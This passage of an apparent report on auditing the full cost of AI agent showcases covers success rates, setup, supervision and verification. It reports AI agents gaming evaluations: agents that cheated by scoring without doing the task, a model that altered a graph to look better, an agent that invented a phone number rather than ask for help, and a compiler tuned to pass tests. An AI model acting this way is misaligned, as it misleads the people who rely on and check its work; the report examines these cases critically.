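In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, organised into 372 groups of related results. According to Liu, about half were unverified at release, and within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. OpenAI also disclosed that it had given the model about 4,000 problems, or about eleven for each group of results and five or six for each manuscript. The success rate depends on how many problems each group covers and how many of the unverified results are correct, but it is clearly far above the Aletheia figure from earlier in the year.

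OpenAI also estimated that each result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro use, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors*. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

These details are more useful than a typical headline cost, but the average time per success should also include time spent on problems that went unsolved. If every problem took three hours, solved or not, the model used 12,000 hours in all, or about 17 for each manuscript and 32 for each group of results. These averages would be higher if the agents worked longest on the problems they couldn't solve, as GPT-6 Astra did in the Erdős test, or if the three hours cover only the successful attempt at a problem that took several. Even several times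 32 hours would be very little time for results of this quality.

The average also mixes very different efforts. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) contrasts the release with OpenAI's earlier work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI spent millions of dollars on computing for that project, in which thousands of agents worked together. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro would therefore be too low an estimate of the cost of a famous theorem, and the Navier–Stokes bill would be too high for an ordinary one.

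On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results, in mathematics, computer science and physics. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". That description is helpful, and it is also a reason to release the failures, since a data set that contains only successes can't show how often the method works.

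### Rates for ordinary work

Showcases tend to involve famous problems or very large programs. Two reports from November 2026 cover everyday tasks inside research organisations, so they give a better idea of what happens to work that wasn't chosen for publicity.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. Success rates varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. If each attempt cost the same, a successful piece of inference code would cost about three times as much as a successful check. A company could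 make its agents look more capable by demonstrating only the checks.

OpenAI's staff chose which tasks to hand over, so selection still affects the success rate. People give agents tasks they expect agents to manage, which raises the rate. As they come to trust the agents, they hand over harder tasks, which lowers it, so the rise from 23% to 46% may understate how much the agents improved. OpenAI also reports that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Because daily spending includes failed attempts, it is a better starting point for an auditor than the cost of any one successful task.

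For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand. None of the models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task, though GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. A score of 82% does not mean that 82% of the work is ready to use. If Epoch AI accepted only work that met its full standard, the observed success rate would be zero and the cost per success unknown. If it were willing to have someone finish the work, the models might already save it a good deal of money, with the finishing counted as a repair cost.

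### What one success proves

A publisher can fairly reply that a showcase was never meant to measure a success rate. A proof is no less correct because an agent needed a thousand attempts to find it, and a security flaw is dangerous however many searches found nothing. People who have to prepare for new abilities need to hear about the first success, because there may be little time left to act once agents succeed reliably.

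The Erdős results support this view. Although 3% is a low score, it meant that an AI system had settled two important open problems without human help, while four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, had settled none. Further attempts showed that the new model could settle both every time, so it would have been a mistake to dismiss the 3% as luck. In security, an attacker may need only one success and can ignore the failures after paying for them.

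This reply is right about what is possible, as long as the success is genuine. Checking errors matter much more when a publisher searches through many attempts. Suppose one attempt in a thousand really succeeds and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the failures. A thousand attempts will then produce about ten false successes and one real one, and a publisher who picks the most impressive result will probably pick a false one. Machine-checked proofs and crashes that anyone can reproduce largely avoid this problem, but a hurried expert's review or an incomplete set of tests does not.

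The reply also doesn't justify the headline cost. Claude Mythos Preview's search shows that an AI system could find a serious flaw in OpenBSD, and that would be just as true if the search had cost $2 million. But a warning should also help people judge how many others could soon do the same, and the cost per success is the right figure for that. Researchers can publish a single success early and give the total cost beside it, as Carlini and colleagues did in two sentences.

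### Fixing the tasks and logging the attempts

The most thorough remedy is to choose the tasks, budget and verifier before any agent starts, and then report every result. *FrontierMath Erdős* does this and publishes the software around the model so others can run the same test. When Adamczewski and Bloom made extra attempts with different settings, they reported them separately and warned readers not to treat them as a benchmark score. Readers can see both the controlled success rate and the best the model achieved with more money and more tries.

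Both are necessary, because a fixed budget has drawbacks. Three of the five conjectures that GPT-6 Astra eventually settled cost more than $300 even in their cheapest successful run, so the controlled test could not have credited them. A fixed set of problems also becomes less useful over time, as solutions enter the training data of later models. And a company that picked 68 problems after trying them privately could follow every other rule and still mislead its readers.

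Logging takes less work and suits showcases better, since the team can still change course. The team would list each project when it starts, record what every attempt cost, and note when and why the project stopped. At publication it would say how many projects were on the list. Outsiders can't reconstruct this record for work done with an unreleased model, because they can't run the model themselves. TechSpot reports that an advisory group of mathematicians asked AI developers to stop testing advanced problems on closed systems. OpenAI refused, saying it needs to keep evaluating its internal models. With a full log, OpenAI could continue those tests and still answer Tao's complaint about unreported failures.

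Where no log of attempts exists, an auditor can at least show how much the cost per success depends on the number of unreported failures. If a team completed one project for $20,000 and tried no others, its cost per success was $20,000. If it also spent $20,000 on each of four similar projects that it abandoned, the figure was $100,000.

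## Pricing the scaffold, the tests and the human work they reuse

Even a complete log of attempts doesn't include what a team spends before the first one. In the full-cost formula, this is the setup cost *S*, spread over the *n* results that use the setup. Nicholas Carlini's C compiler, which Anthropic presented in February 2026, is a good case for working out *S* because Carlini describes both the preparation and the bill.

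### Two weeks and 2,000 sessions

Carlini asked 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler that could compile the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. They had to write it in the Rust language, using only its standard library. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents read 2 billion tokens and wrote 140 million. The model usage cost just under $20,000, or about $10 a session, and the compiler was 100,000 lines long.

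The scaffold was simple. Each agent had its own copy of the code in an isolated environment, and a short loop started a new session whenever the last one ended. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared project. If two agents claimed the same task, the version-control software made the second choose another. No agent managed the others, though Carlini gave some of them ongoing jobs such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

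Most of Carlini's effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. Carlini found good compiler test suites, wrote build scripts and checks for open-source programs, watched the agents for mistakes and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, agents that added features kept breaking older ones, so Carlini set up automatic checks to block such changes. The tests also had to suit a language model. They printed only a few lines, because long printouts crowd out useful information. A fast mode ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases, because the agents would otherwise spend hours testing.

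Before the agents reached the kernel, each could work on a different failing test or small program. Compiling the kernel was one huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini's solution was a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established open-source C compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files to GCC and try again. Halving the number of possible files with each build would find one faulty file among a thousand in about ten builds. The agents could then work on different bugs in different files.

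### What the $20,000 leaves out

The figure covers model usage for the final two-week run. It leaves out:

- Carlini's time, for which the write-up gives no hours
- help from others at Anthropic, eight of whom Carlini thanks by name
- the computers that ran the agents' environments and compiled the test programs
- earlier attempts at the same project, which Carlini had used to test the whole Claude 4 series
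- the existing test suites, GCC and the open-source programs that the agents practised on, all of which other people had written

The iPhone app team recorded its setup hours, so an auditor can price them directly, but has to try several values for the hours Carlini spent on the compiler. At $100 an hour, two weeks of his full-time work would add $8,000, and two months would add about $35,000. After five weeks, his time would cost more than the model bill.

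The earlier attempts are harder to classify. Carlini reports that the first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and that Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but could not compile any large real project. Those runs are part of what Anthropic spent to get this compiler. Someone starting today with a better model would not need to repeat them, but might have to rediscover whatever Carlini learned about designing the tests.

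Carlini says the bill is a fraction of what it would have cost to write the compiler by hand, and this is very likely still true once the missing costs are included. At $100 an hour, $20,000 pays for 25 working days, so a programmer would have to write 4,000 lines a day. Even if the full cost were $50,000, the programmer would have to write 1,600 lines a day, far more than people normally manage on a program this complex.

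### What the agents delivered

The compiler can build a version of Linux that boots on three processor families. It also compiles large programs such as the database PostgreSQL, passes 99% of most compiler test suites, and can compile and run the game Doom.

Carlini reports that the compiler fails on some projects and is not a drop-in replacement for a real one. The programs it produces run less efficiently than those GCC produces with all optimisations turned off. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration video. Linux also needs a small piece of 16-bit code to start up on x86 processors. The agents' version was over 60 kilobytes, above the 32-kilobyte limit, so the compiler calls GCC for that step. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new changes frequently broke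 things that already worked.

Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework and the C compiler Clang, read the code and its history. *The Claude C Compiler* (Lattner, 2026) describes a competent textbook implementation, like one a strong undergraduate team might build early in a project. Lattner saw nothing new in its design but considers it a milestone that an AI system kept such a large program coherent. The main criticism is that several design choices seem aimed at passing the tests. Lattner expects the compiler to do poorly on programs outside its test suite and thinks the project's bug reports confirm this. The tests had in effect become the specification, so building a compiler that handled more programs would have required more tests and raised the setup cost.

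Carlini also calls the project a clean-room implementation, because the agents had no internet access. The term usually means that the builders have never seen the original. According to Lattner, GCC and LLVM were clearly in the model's training data, and Claude "effectively translated large swaths of them into Rust". Lattner, who learned from GCC while building Clang, doesn't object to this.

If that is right, GCC served the project as training material, a source of tests, the reference for the kernel and a working part of the result. Carlini paid for none of it, so leaving it out of the $20,000 is not a mistake. But a team whose project has no equivalent of GCC can't expect a similar bill.

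### Three kinds of setup cost

An auditor can divide setup into a general scaffold, a task-specific environment and existing human work. Each needs a separate price because each contributes to a different number of later results.

The general scaffold is software that could run agents on almost any task, like Carlini's loop and system for claiming tasks. It is often free to the user. Celia Chen (2026) explains in *Unlocking the Codex harness* that a single scaffold runs Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, on the web, on the command line, in code editors and in a Mac app. OpenAI has released it as open source, so an outside team pays only for the time it takes to install and adapt it. A team that builds its own scaffold should add up the cost of its hours and trial runs, including abandoned designs like the ones that preceded FastRender, and divide the total among all the projects that will use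 the scaffold.

A free scaffold may still depend on spending elsewhere. Gabriel Chua of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), says the company trains its Codex models with the scaffold present. Customers presumably pay for that training through token prices, and a team that pairs the scaffold with another model may have to do some of the same work itself. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition entries that ran an open-source Qwen model on the free Codex software. Making them competitive took a great deal of work. To fit the model onto the permitted hardware, Frieder removed parts of it, stored much of the rest at three-bit precision and modified the software that served it. Two of the entries also used versions of the model with extra training. Frieder attributes the high scores to the combination of many such choices.

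The task-specific environment is everything a team prepares for one project, such as tests, instructions and tools for inspecting the result. Its cost is the labor that goes into it, plus any model usage. Only part of it can be reused. Carlini's kernel test would suit another C compiler and might be adapted for a different language, but it would be useless for a browser.

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a much larger environment at OpenAI, used to build an internal software product with no handwritten code. Three engineers, later seven, directed Codex for five months and produced about a million lines. Early progress was slow because the agents lacked the tools and structure they needed, and providing these became the engineers' main job. Lopopolo estimates that the project took a tenth of the time writing the code by hand would have taken. At $100 an hour, three engineers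 for five months would cost about $260,000 and seven would cost about $610,000, excluding model usage, which Lopopolo doesn't report. The million lines include tests, internal tools and documentation as well as the product, so pricing the environment separately and also counting it as output would count it twice.

Inherited human work includes existing test suites, specifications, reference programs and earlier designs. The compiler project had GCC, vinext had the tests for Next.js, and the engineer who moved the JavaScript tool Bun to Rust had Bun's own test suite. The publisher pays nothing for this work. To estimate what a different project would cost, the auditor should include the cost of replacing the parts that the agents used. For the compiler, that would be far less than the cost of developing GCC over several decades, because a team without GCC would need only enough tests and worked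 examples to guide its agents.

When a team can't replace the inherited work at a reasonable price, or chooses not to, the lack of it adds cost through other terms in the formula. Without a test suite, experts have to check each attempt by hand, which raises *v*, or the agents get less feedback and fail more often, which lowers *p*. An auditor who sets *S* low because a project has no tests should therefore raise *v* or lower *p*.

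### Reuse changes the price

The parts of the setup are reused to different extents, so each needs its own *n*. Suppose a team plans several compilers that each need $20,000 of model usage. The general scaffold is free. The environment costs $30,000 the first time, with $20,000 for parts that later projects can reuse and $10,000 for work that each project has to repeat. If no test suite or reference program exists, creating them adds a one-time cost of $200,000. The table uses these invented numbers and leaves out failed attempts, supervision, checking and repair.

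| Projects sharing the setup (*n*) | Cost per project if tests and a reference exist | Cost per project if the team must create them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $50,000 | $250,000 |
| 5 | $34,000 | $74,000 |
| 20 | $31,000 | $41,000 |

Without inherited work, a single project costs five times as much, but across 20 projects the increase is only a third. The headline cost would be $20,000 per project in every case, but the full cost never falls below $30,000 because each project needs its own $10,000 of preparation.

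The auditor also has to decide what to count in *n*. The agents on OpenAI's product made about 1,500 changes that went into the code. If each change is a result, the cost of all the engineers' time averages between $170 and $400 per change, which is cheap for software work. If the product is the result, *n* is one and the first-time cost is at least $260,000. Lopopolo warns that the agents' abilities depend heavily on the tools built for that project and that others should not expect the same without a similar investment.

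Planned reuse may not happen. There is little demand for another C compiler when GCC is free, so the cost of Carlini's tests will be spread over few later compilers. But Carlini also uses the project to test new models, and for that purpose *n* grows with each model Anthropic tries. Companies can also increase *n* deliberately. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on the software writer Martin Fowler's website about Lopopolo's account, suggests sharing templates across an organisation, but cautions that a scaffold can capture only part of what experienced developers know.

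The setup also has to be maintained. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance in one large instruction file, which soon filled with outdated rules. They replaced it with a short guide to a set of smaller documents, and an agent now regularly looks for documents that no longer match the code. The engineers also spent every Friday cleaning up poor code, which would cost $2,400 a week for three people at $100 an hour. They later wrote their standards down as rules and had agents make most of the corrections, each of which a person can usually review in under a minute. This replaced much of the weekly cost with a setup cost, but somebody still has to keep the rules current.

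### The same model with two scaffolds

A small change to the scaffold can make a large difference to a model's score. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, introduced a test in which a model plays unfamiliar puzzle games without being told the rules or the goal. The score depends on how many levels the model completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% in November 2026. It got that score with a scaffold adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard scaffold, which is the same for every company's models, it scored 70.3%, according to Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*.

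The two scaffolds differ mainly in what the model can remember. With the standard one, it keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs for the previous version of the model, at several settings for how much it reasons:

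| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% for $38,166 | 98.0% for $21,298 |

The model performed better and cost less to run with the adapted scaffold. On games it solved with both scaffolds, it used about half as many tokens with the adapted one, presumably because it didn't have to work out the game again at every move. At maximum effort, this saved almost $8,800 per run. If an engineer at $100 an hour had needed two weeks to make the change, the saving from one run would have covered the $8,000 cost.

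A user may need much less time than that to make the change. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that turning on the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output tokens to a sixth. Engineers had to study the model's failed games to find the problem, but others can now copy the solution for almost nothing. The money spent on a scaffold is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps, and an auditor should ask for the exact settings as well as the bill.

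OpenAI has an interest in showing its models at their best, but its point about memory is sound, since customers can use these features. ARC Prize also had a good reason to leave them out. It wanted to compare models without provider-specific settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The choice can change which model comes first. Faisal gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 81.2% on the standard scaffold, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas ARC Prize's results page lists it at 97.72%, slightly behind Astra. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of score.

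### Will better models make scaffolds unnecessary?

If new models soon need less help, today's setup costs will be a poor guide to the costs of future projects. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support this. In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues described an elaborate scaffold in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. It made a model write each game's rules as a program, test them against what had happened and use them to plan its moves. By their own measurement, GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 95% on the public games with this scaffold, although they reran low-scoring games at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Less than two months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a different set of games with only the simpler adapted scaffold. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, it wrote its own planners and search programs for each game, so model usage replaced work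 that people might otherwise have done.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* overstates its case. OpenAI's best score on the standard scaffold rose from 7.8% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 62.7% with GPT-6 Astra, so the model itself had improved greatly. But the gap of almost 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra shows that the scaffold still mattered in November.

These games can't show whether agents still need good tests, because they signal when the model has reached a new level, and most software doesn't. Carlini found that the tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Opus 4.6 is ten months old, and current models would probably make fewer mistakes on the compiler. They would still need some way to find out what its users want, since Lattner criticized the agents for focusing too narrowly on passing the tests. Vinext's tests also did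 not cover its most serious security flaw.

Better models can reduce the cost of tests by writing them. Codex wrote all the tests for OpenAI's product, but the engineers still chose what to work on, turned users' complaints into requirements and checked the results. Where a reference program exists, an agent can run it to generate as many examples as needed. The cost of writing tests is therefore falling faster than the cost of deciding what they should require, especially when a project has no reference to copy.

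An auditor should assume a short useful life for scaffold code that makes up for a model's weaknesses. If a new model makes the code unnecessary after two months, its whole cost has to be divided among the few projects completed in that time. A good test suite stays useful for as long as the requirements stay the same, so its cost can be spread over later models too.

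## Measuring human supervision

Most of the setup is finished when a run starts, but people usually continue to watch the agent, answer its questions, restart it after crashes and redirect it when it goes wrong. In the full-cost formula, *h* is the cost of this supervision for one attempt. Publishers rarely report it.

Kapoor and colleagues label the human role in each of the ten showcases they surveyed. They classify five as setup only, two as monitoring, two as collaboration with the agent, and the tenth as a mix of autonomous and guided runs. The labels don't include hours of human work, and the same label can cover very different amounts of it. FastRender counts as "setup-only", although Lin's team rewrote the agents' instructions between runs. The C compiler counts as "monitoring", although Carlini kept designing new tests for the agents.

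Supervision can also determine whether a project succeeds. In the tenth showcase, Dimitris Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train an AI model to work as a general-purpose computer. On their own, both agents cheated by finding ways to score well without doing the task. With human guidance, one succeeded. Someone who paid for the same model usage without the guidance would probably have got a failed result.

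### What to log

An intervention is any human act during a run that changes what the agent does or can do. For each one, a log should record:

- who stepped in, since an expert's hour costs more than an assistant's
- when it happened and what the agent was doing
- why the person stepped in
- how long it took, including the time spent finding the problem
- whether the agent could have gone on without it

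Rules require some human interventions, such as signing off on a release. Faulty equipment makes others necessary, such as restarting a crashed program. The rest make up for the agent's shortcomings. All three kinds count towards the cost, but only the last counts against a claim that the agent worked autonomously.

The cause of an intervention also affects how supervision time will change. Better models should need less help, and an engineer can fix a recurring crash once, which replaces repeated interventions with one-time setup work. But a sign-off required by a rule will take just as long with a better model.

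A supervisor who never steps in still spends time watching. One way to include this is

*h* = *w* × (*f* × *T* + *i*)

where *w* is the supervisor's hourly wage, *T* is the number of hours they are responsible for the run, *f* is the share of their attention it takes, and *i* is the number of hours spent on interventions. Suppose someone gives a 40-hour run a tenth of their attention and spends two more hours on interventions. At $100 an hour, supervision costs $600, but a log that recorded only the interventions would give $200. Watching time can add up over a long project, such as the 11 days in which Jarred Sumner supervised the agents that moved Bun to Rust.

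### The App Store experiment

The iPhone app was the first experiment in CRUX, a series of tests that Kapoor and colleagues plan to run regularly. The team did two trial runs without submitting anything to Apple, and these exposed bugs in the scaffold. In the real run, people stepped in five times over 45 minutes of work on a breathing-exercise app and ten days of waiting for Apple.

| What a person did | Times | Cause |
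|---|---|---|
| Logged in to the developer account and approved security prompts | 2 | Apple blocks simulated clicks on sensitive dialogs |
| Approved the app's release | 1 | Apple's policy |
| Restarted the scaffold after a crash | 1 | Faulty equipment |
| Reminded the agent about login details it already had | 1 | The agent had lost track of them |

Only the last of these was avoidable. The agent could not find the login details and asked for help, and a team member suggested reusing the ones it had. The agent then found a key to Apple's system already stored in the expected place and continued without logging in. It might have recovered alone if it had searched more thoroughly before asking.

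The researchers acknowledge that blaming the crash on equipment was a judgement call. It makes sense for assessing what the model can do, but someone planning to use the same scaffold should count the crash against the whole system, because it could happen again.

The three interventions Apple required could matter to anyone submitting apps in bulk, though they don't reflect badly on the agent. At five minutes each and $100 an hour, they would cost $25 per app, as much as the model usage for building it. A spammer could hire cheaper help and might need to log in only once for many apps.

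The count of five leaves out a case where the agent should have asked for help and didn't. Apple's form required a phone number, so the agent entered a fake one reserved for use in fiction. Nobody noticed until a later round of review, and Apple approved the app anyway. The researchers had told the agent they would judge it on how often it needed avoidable help, and Kapoor and colleagues think this may have encouraged it to invent the number. A low intervention count can mean that an agent needed little help or that nobody caught its mistakes.

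The team checked on the agent once a day. When the run cost $35 an hour, an agent that got stuck in a loop just after one check could have spent $840 before the next. The researchers plan to add automatic monitoring to future experiments, possibly with a second agent to watch the first. This would replace some human monitoring with model usage, though someone would still have to respond to the alerts.

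The same run supports several prices:

| What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|
| Model usage for building and submitting the app | $25 |
| All model usage during the ten-day run | $991 |
| The run plus setup (eight person-hours and $50) | about $1,840 |
| The run, setup and supervision | about $2,200 |

The labour is priced at $100 an hour. Kapoor and colleagues did not publish how long the checks and interventions took, so the last row is based on an assumed 15 minutes for each of ten daily checks and for each intervention, or 3.75 hours in all. The total would be about $2,050 with five minutes per check and nearly $3,000 with an hour per check.

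The $25 figure is a fair estimate of the model usage needed to make a simple app and fill in Apple's forms. The $991, which the researchers round to $1,000, mostly reflects how often the agent checked for news. The last figure is closest to what the experiment cost the people who ran it, although it excludes their analysis of the logs. If a better scaffold cut model usage to $100, the assumed supervision would cost almost four times as much as the model.

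### Two physicists' records

Few showcases report supervision hours, but *Vibe physics* does. Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist, wrote it after supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a particle physics calculation in December 2025. He gave the agent only text prompts, and did not edit its files or paste in his own calculations. He considers the resulting physics paper a valuable contribution to the field.

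The project took two weeks, 270 sessions and 110 drafts. It used about 27.5 million input tokens and 8.6 million output tokens, which would cost about $350 at the model's list prices of $5 and $25 per million. The cost would be higher if these counts leave out text reread from the cache. Schwartz estimates 50 to 60 hours of human oversight. At $100 an hour, that time would cost $5,000 to $6,000, around 15 times as much as the tokens.

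Counting messages would have been a poor substitute for counting hours. The project produced 51,248 messages, about one for every four seconds of oversight, so Schwartz can't have written more than a small share of them.

The length of an intervention is also a poor guide to how much human time it takes. The whole paper depended on a formula that was wrong because Claude had carried something over from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz corrected this with a two-sentence prompt, but he took hours to verify the problem. Claude had also altered a graph to make it look better, and Schwartz concluded that he would have to check every step himself. His oversight hours presumably include this checking, so an auditor who uses them for *h* should not count the same hours again under *v*.

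Before he began, Schwartz asked all the leading models to produce the paper from a single prompt, and all failed. That is good evidence that the agent needed supervision, but it can't show which interventions were essential.

Nguyen (2026), in *Physics Is All You Need?*, tried to answer that question for each problem separately. Nguyen supervised Claude Code for 12 working days while it wrote software that predicts how galaxies cluster. An established program provided the correct answers for the tests. Nguyen lists 15 events and concludes that the agent resolved ten alone, a physicist's observation sped up two, and three needed a physicist's judgement.

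The agent spent 33 of its 57 sessions adjusting numbers in a design that could not represent the physics. When Nguyen first asked it in general terms to reconsider the design, it reaffirmed its choice. It changed the design only after Nguyen named the physical effect it had missed, and then finished the redesign in a single session. Giving help in stages like this is an easy way to find out how much help an agent needs.

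Nguyen later adopted a rule that a person should step in after five to ten sessions without progress. Nguyen estimated that this would have caught the problem at session 30 instead of 56. Supervising less had saved some of Nguyen's time but used about 26 extra model sessions.

Nguyen acknowledges the log's weaknesses. The development notes recorded each fix but not who had proposed it, so the classification relies partly on memory. A second pass through the same notes produced a different rating for the level of help in three of the 15 cases. The count of ten autonomous events is also questionable, because one of them is the agent's introduction of a correction factor with no physical basis, which Nguyen rejected within the hour.

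Even this unusually detailed record isn't enough to calculate the full cost. The session transcripts were gone when Nguyen tried to add up the model usage, and the paper gives working days but not hours of supervision. Twelve eight-hour days of supervision would cost $9,600 at $100 an hour, but the actual cost was probably much lower because Nguyen mostly left the agent alone.

### Grades of autonomy

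Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research*, propose summarising human involvement in AI-assisted mathematics as a grade, and apply this to the work of Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent. They worry that misleading claims spread easily because only a few experts can judge most new results.

Their scheme, modelled on the levels for self-driving cars, gives each result a letter and a number. H means the mathematics is mainly human, C that people and AI both made essential contributions, and A that AI produced the core content without essential human help. The numbers run from 0, for negligible novelty, to 4, for a landmark breakthrough. Feng and colleagues give an A2 to a paper on certain constants in geometry, meaning it is essentially autonomous and publishable. Three of Aletheia's solutions to Erdős problems get an A0, so a headline about "autonomous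 mathematics" could refer to these solutions or to the geometry paper.

People also worked on the results that received an A. They posed the questions, and human authors wrote the final version of every paper because they believe only people can take responsibility for one.

Feng and colleagues also propose a "human-AI interaction card", which lists the main requests and what each side contributed, with a link to the raw prompts and outputs. The card for the geometry paper shows three requests and three correct solutions. Another card shows that Aletheia outlined a proof and the human authors worked out the details. This is more informative than the letter C, but it doesn't show whether working out the details took an afternoon or several months. If each entry also included the hours spent, the card would cover most of what an auditor needs.

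Other schemes also describe people's roles instead of the time they spend. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* names its five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. A user at the observer level may still spend all day watching the agent. At the highest level in *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide to research with AI, the agent runs experiments by itself, but the researcher still reviews intermediate results, steers the work and verifies it.

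A single grade can also average over very different kinds of work. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a developer report on an AI model for mathematics and search, grades each task in the project separately on a five-level scale. AI reached level 4 at running experiments and at deployment, but only level 2 at designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm. An auditor estimating *h* should look first at the tasks with the lowest grades, which probably took most of the human time.

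### Why remembered hours mislead

When nobody keeps a log, publishers have to estimate hours from memory. A 2025 METR trial gives a reason to distrust such estimates. Sixteen experienced open-source developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) recounts that the developers were 19% slower with AI but thought it had made them faster. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

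By those figures, a task that takes 100 minutes without AI took developers 119 minutes with it, but they believed AI had cut the time by 20%. They may have underestimated the time they spent, overestimated how long the task would otherwise have taken, or both. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than the slowdown itself.

METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) describes a larger experiment that began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR estimates that AI cut the time per task by 18% among developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from a 38% cut to a 9% increase. For new recruits, the estimate was a 4% cut, with an interval from a 15% cut to a 9% increase. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

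METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by late 2025, but considers the data unreliable. Some developers refused to work without AI, so they could not serve as a comparison. Others held work back from the experiment because they expected AI to speed it up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The experiment may therefore have missed the cases in which AI helped most. Many developers also ran agents on several tasks at once, which made it hard to measure how long each task took. Bowley criticises posts that presented the 18% as an established productivity gain.

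Models have improved so much since then that none of these percentages describes current productivity. But better models don't help people remember how much time they spent, and supervising several agents at once probably makes that harder.

These results suggest caution about claims of time saved. Schwartz estimates that his paper would have taken him three to five months without AI. At 40 hours a week, that is roughly 520 to 870 hours, or about 10 to 16 times the oversight he reports. The saving would still be large if he were wrong by a factor of two. However, he could have timed his supervision, whereas nobody can measure how long the paper would have taken him without AI.

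If a team kept no log, the timestamps on its prompts can show which days someone worked and roughly for how long. They don't capture time spent reading or thinking between prompts, and they are available only if the team kept its transcripts.

### Concealed labour

In the extreme case, a company credits AI with work done by people. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with securities and wire fraud. Saniger had raised more than $40 million after telling investors that Nate used AI to complete online purchases automatically. Prosecutors alleged that Nate's actual automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed purchases by hand.

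Leaving supervision hours out of a write-up is much less serious and is usually not meant to deceive. But in both cases outsiders will expect costs to fall with scale more than they do. If a person has to complete every purchase, the thousandth purchase takes as much labour as the first. An auditor who suspects hidden labour can ask how paid hours changed as the volume of work grew.

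## Pricing verification and repair

When an agent stops, someone still has to check its work and fix any errors. In the full-cost formula, every attempt costs *v* to check, and each result the user keeps costs *r* to repair. Either can exceed the cost of producing the work. In OpenAI's GDPval test, GPT-5 used less than a dollar of model time per task, while Patwardhan and colleagues put the cost of an expert's review at $86.

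Falling token prices make AI work cheaper to produce but don't help the expert checking it read faster. The expert also can't know in advance where the mistakes are, so they spend much of their reading time on parts that turn out to be fine.

### From proof checkers to expert judgement

Checking is cheapest for a mathematical proof written in a language such as Lean, with every step spelled out so a computer can confirm it. The results OpenAI announced on 26 October included a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October, and a Lean version existed the next day. Because OpenAI published both, anyone can repeat the check for little more than the cost of computer time, without trusting the company or its model.

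A person still has to confirm that the Lean statement matches the conjecture, because the computer would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Translating a proof into Lean also takes work, but it only has to be done once, and every later check takes almost no effort.

Software with a thorough test suite comes next. The tests also cost very little to run, but they cover only the problems their writers anticipated, as vinext's security flaws showed. Most professional work has no such tests, so an expert has to read it. For research, even an expert in the general field may not be enough. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) write in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that grading an AI-written paper in depth takes days and requires an expert on the exact question.

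| Result | Who or what checks it | Cost of a check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
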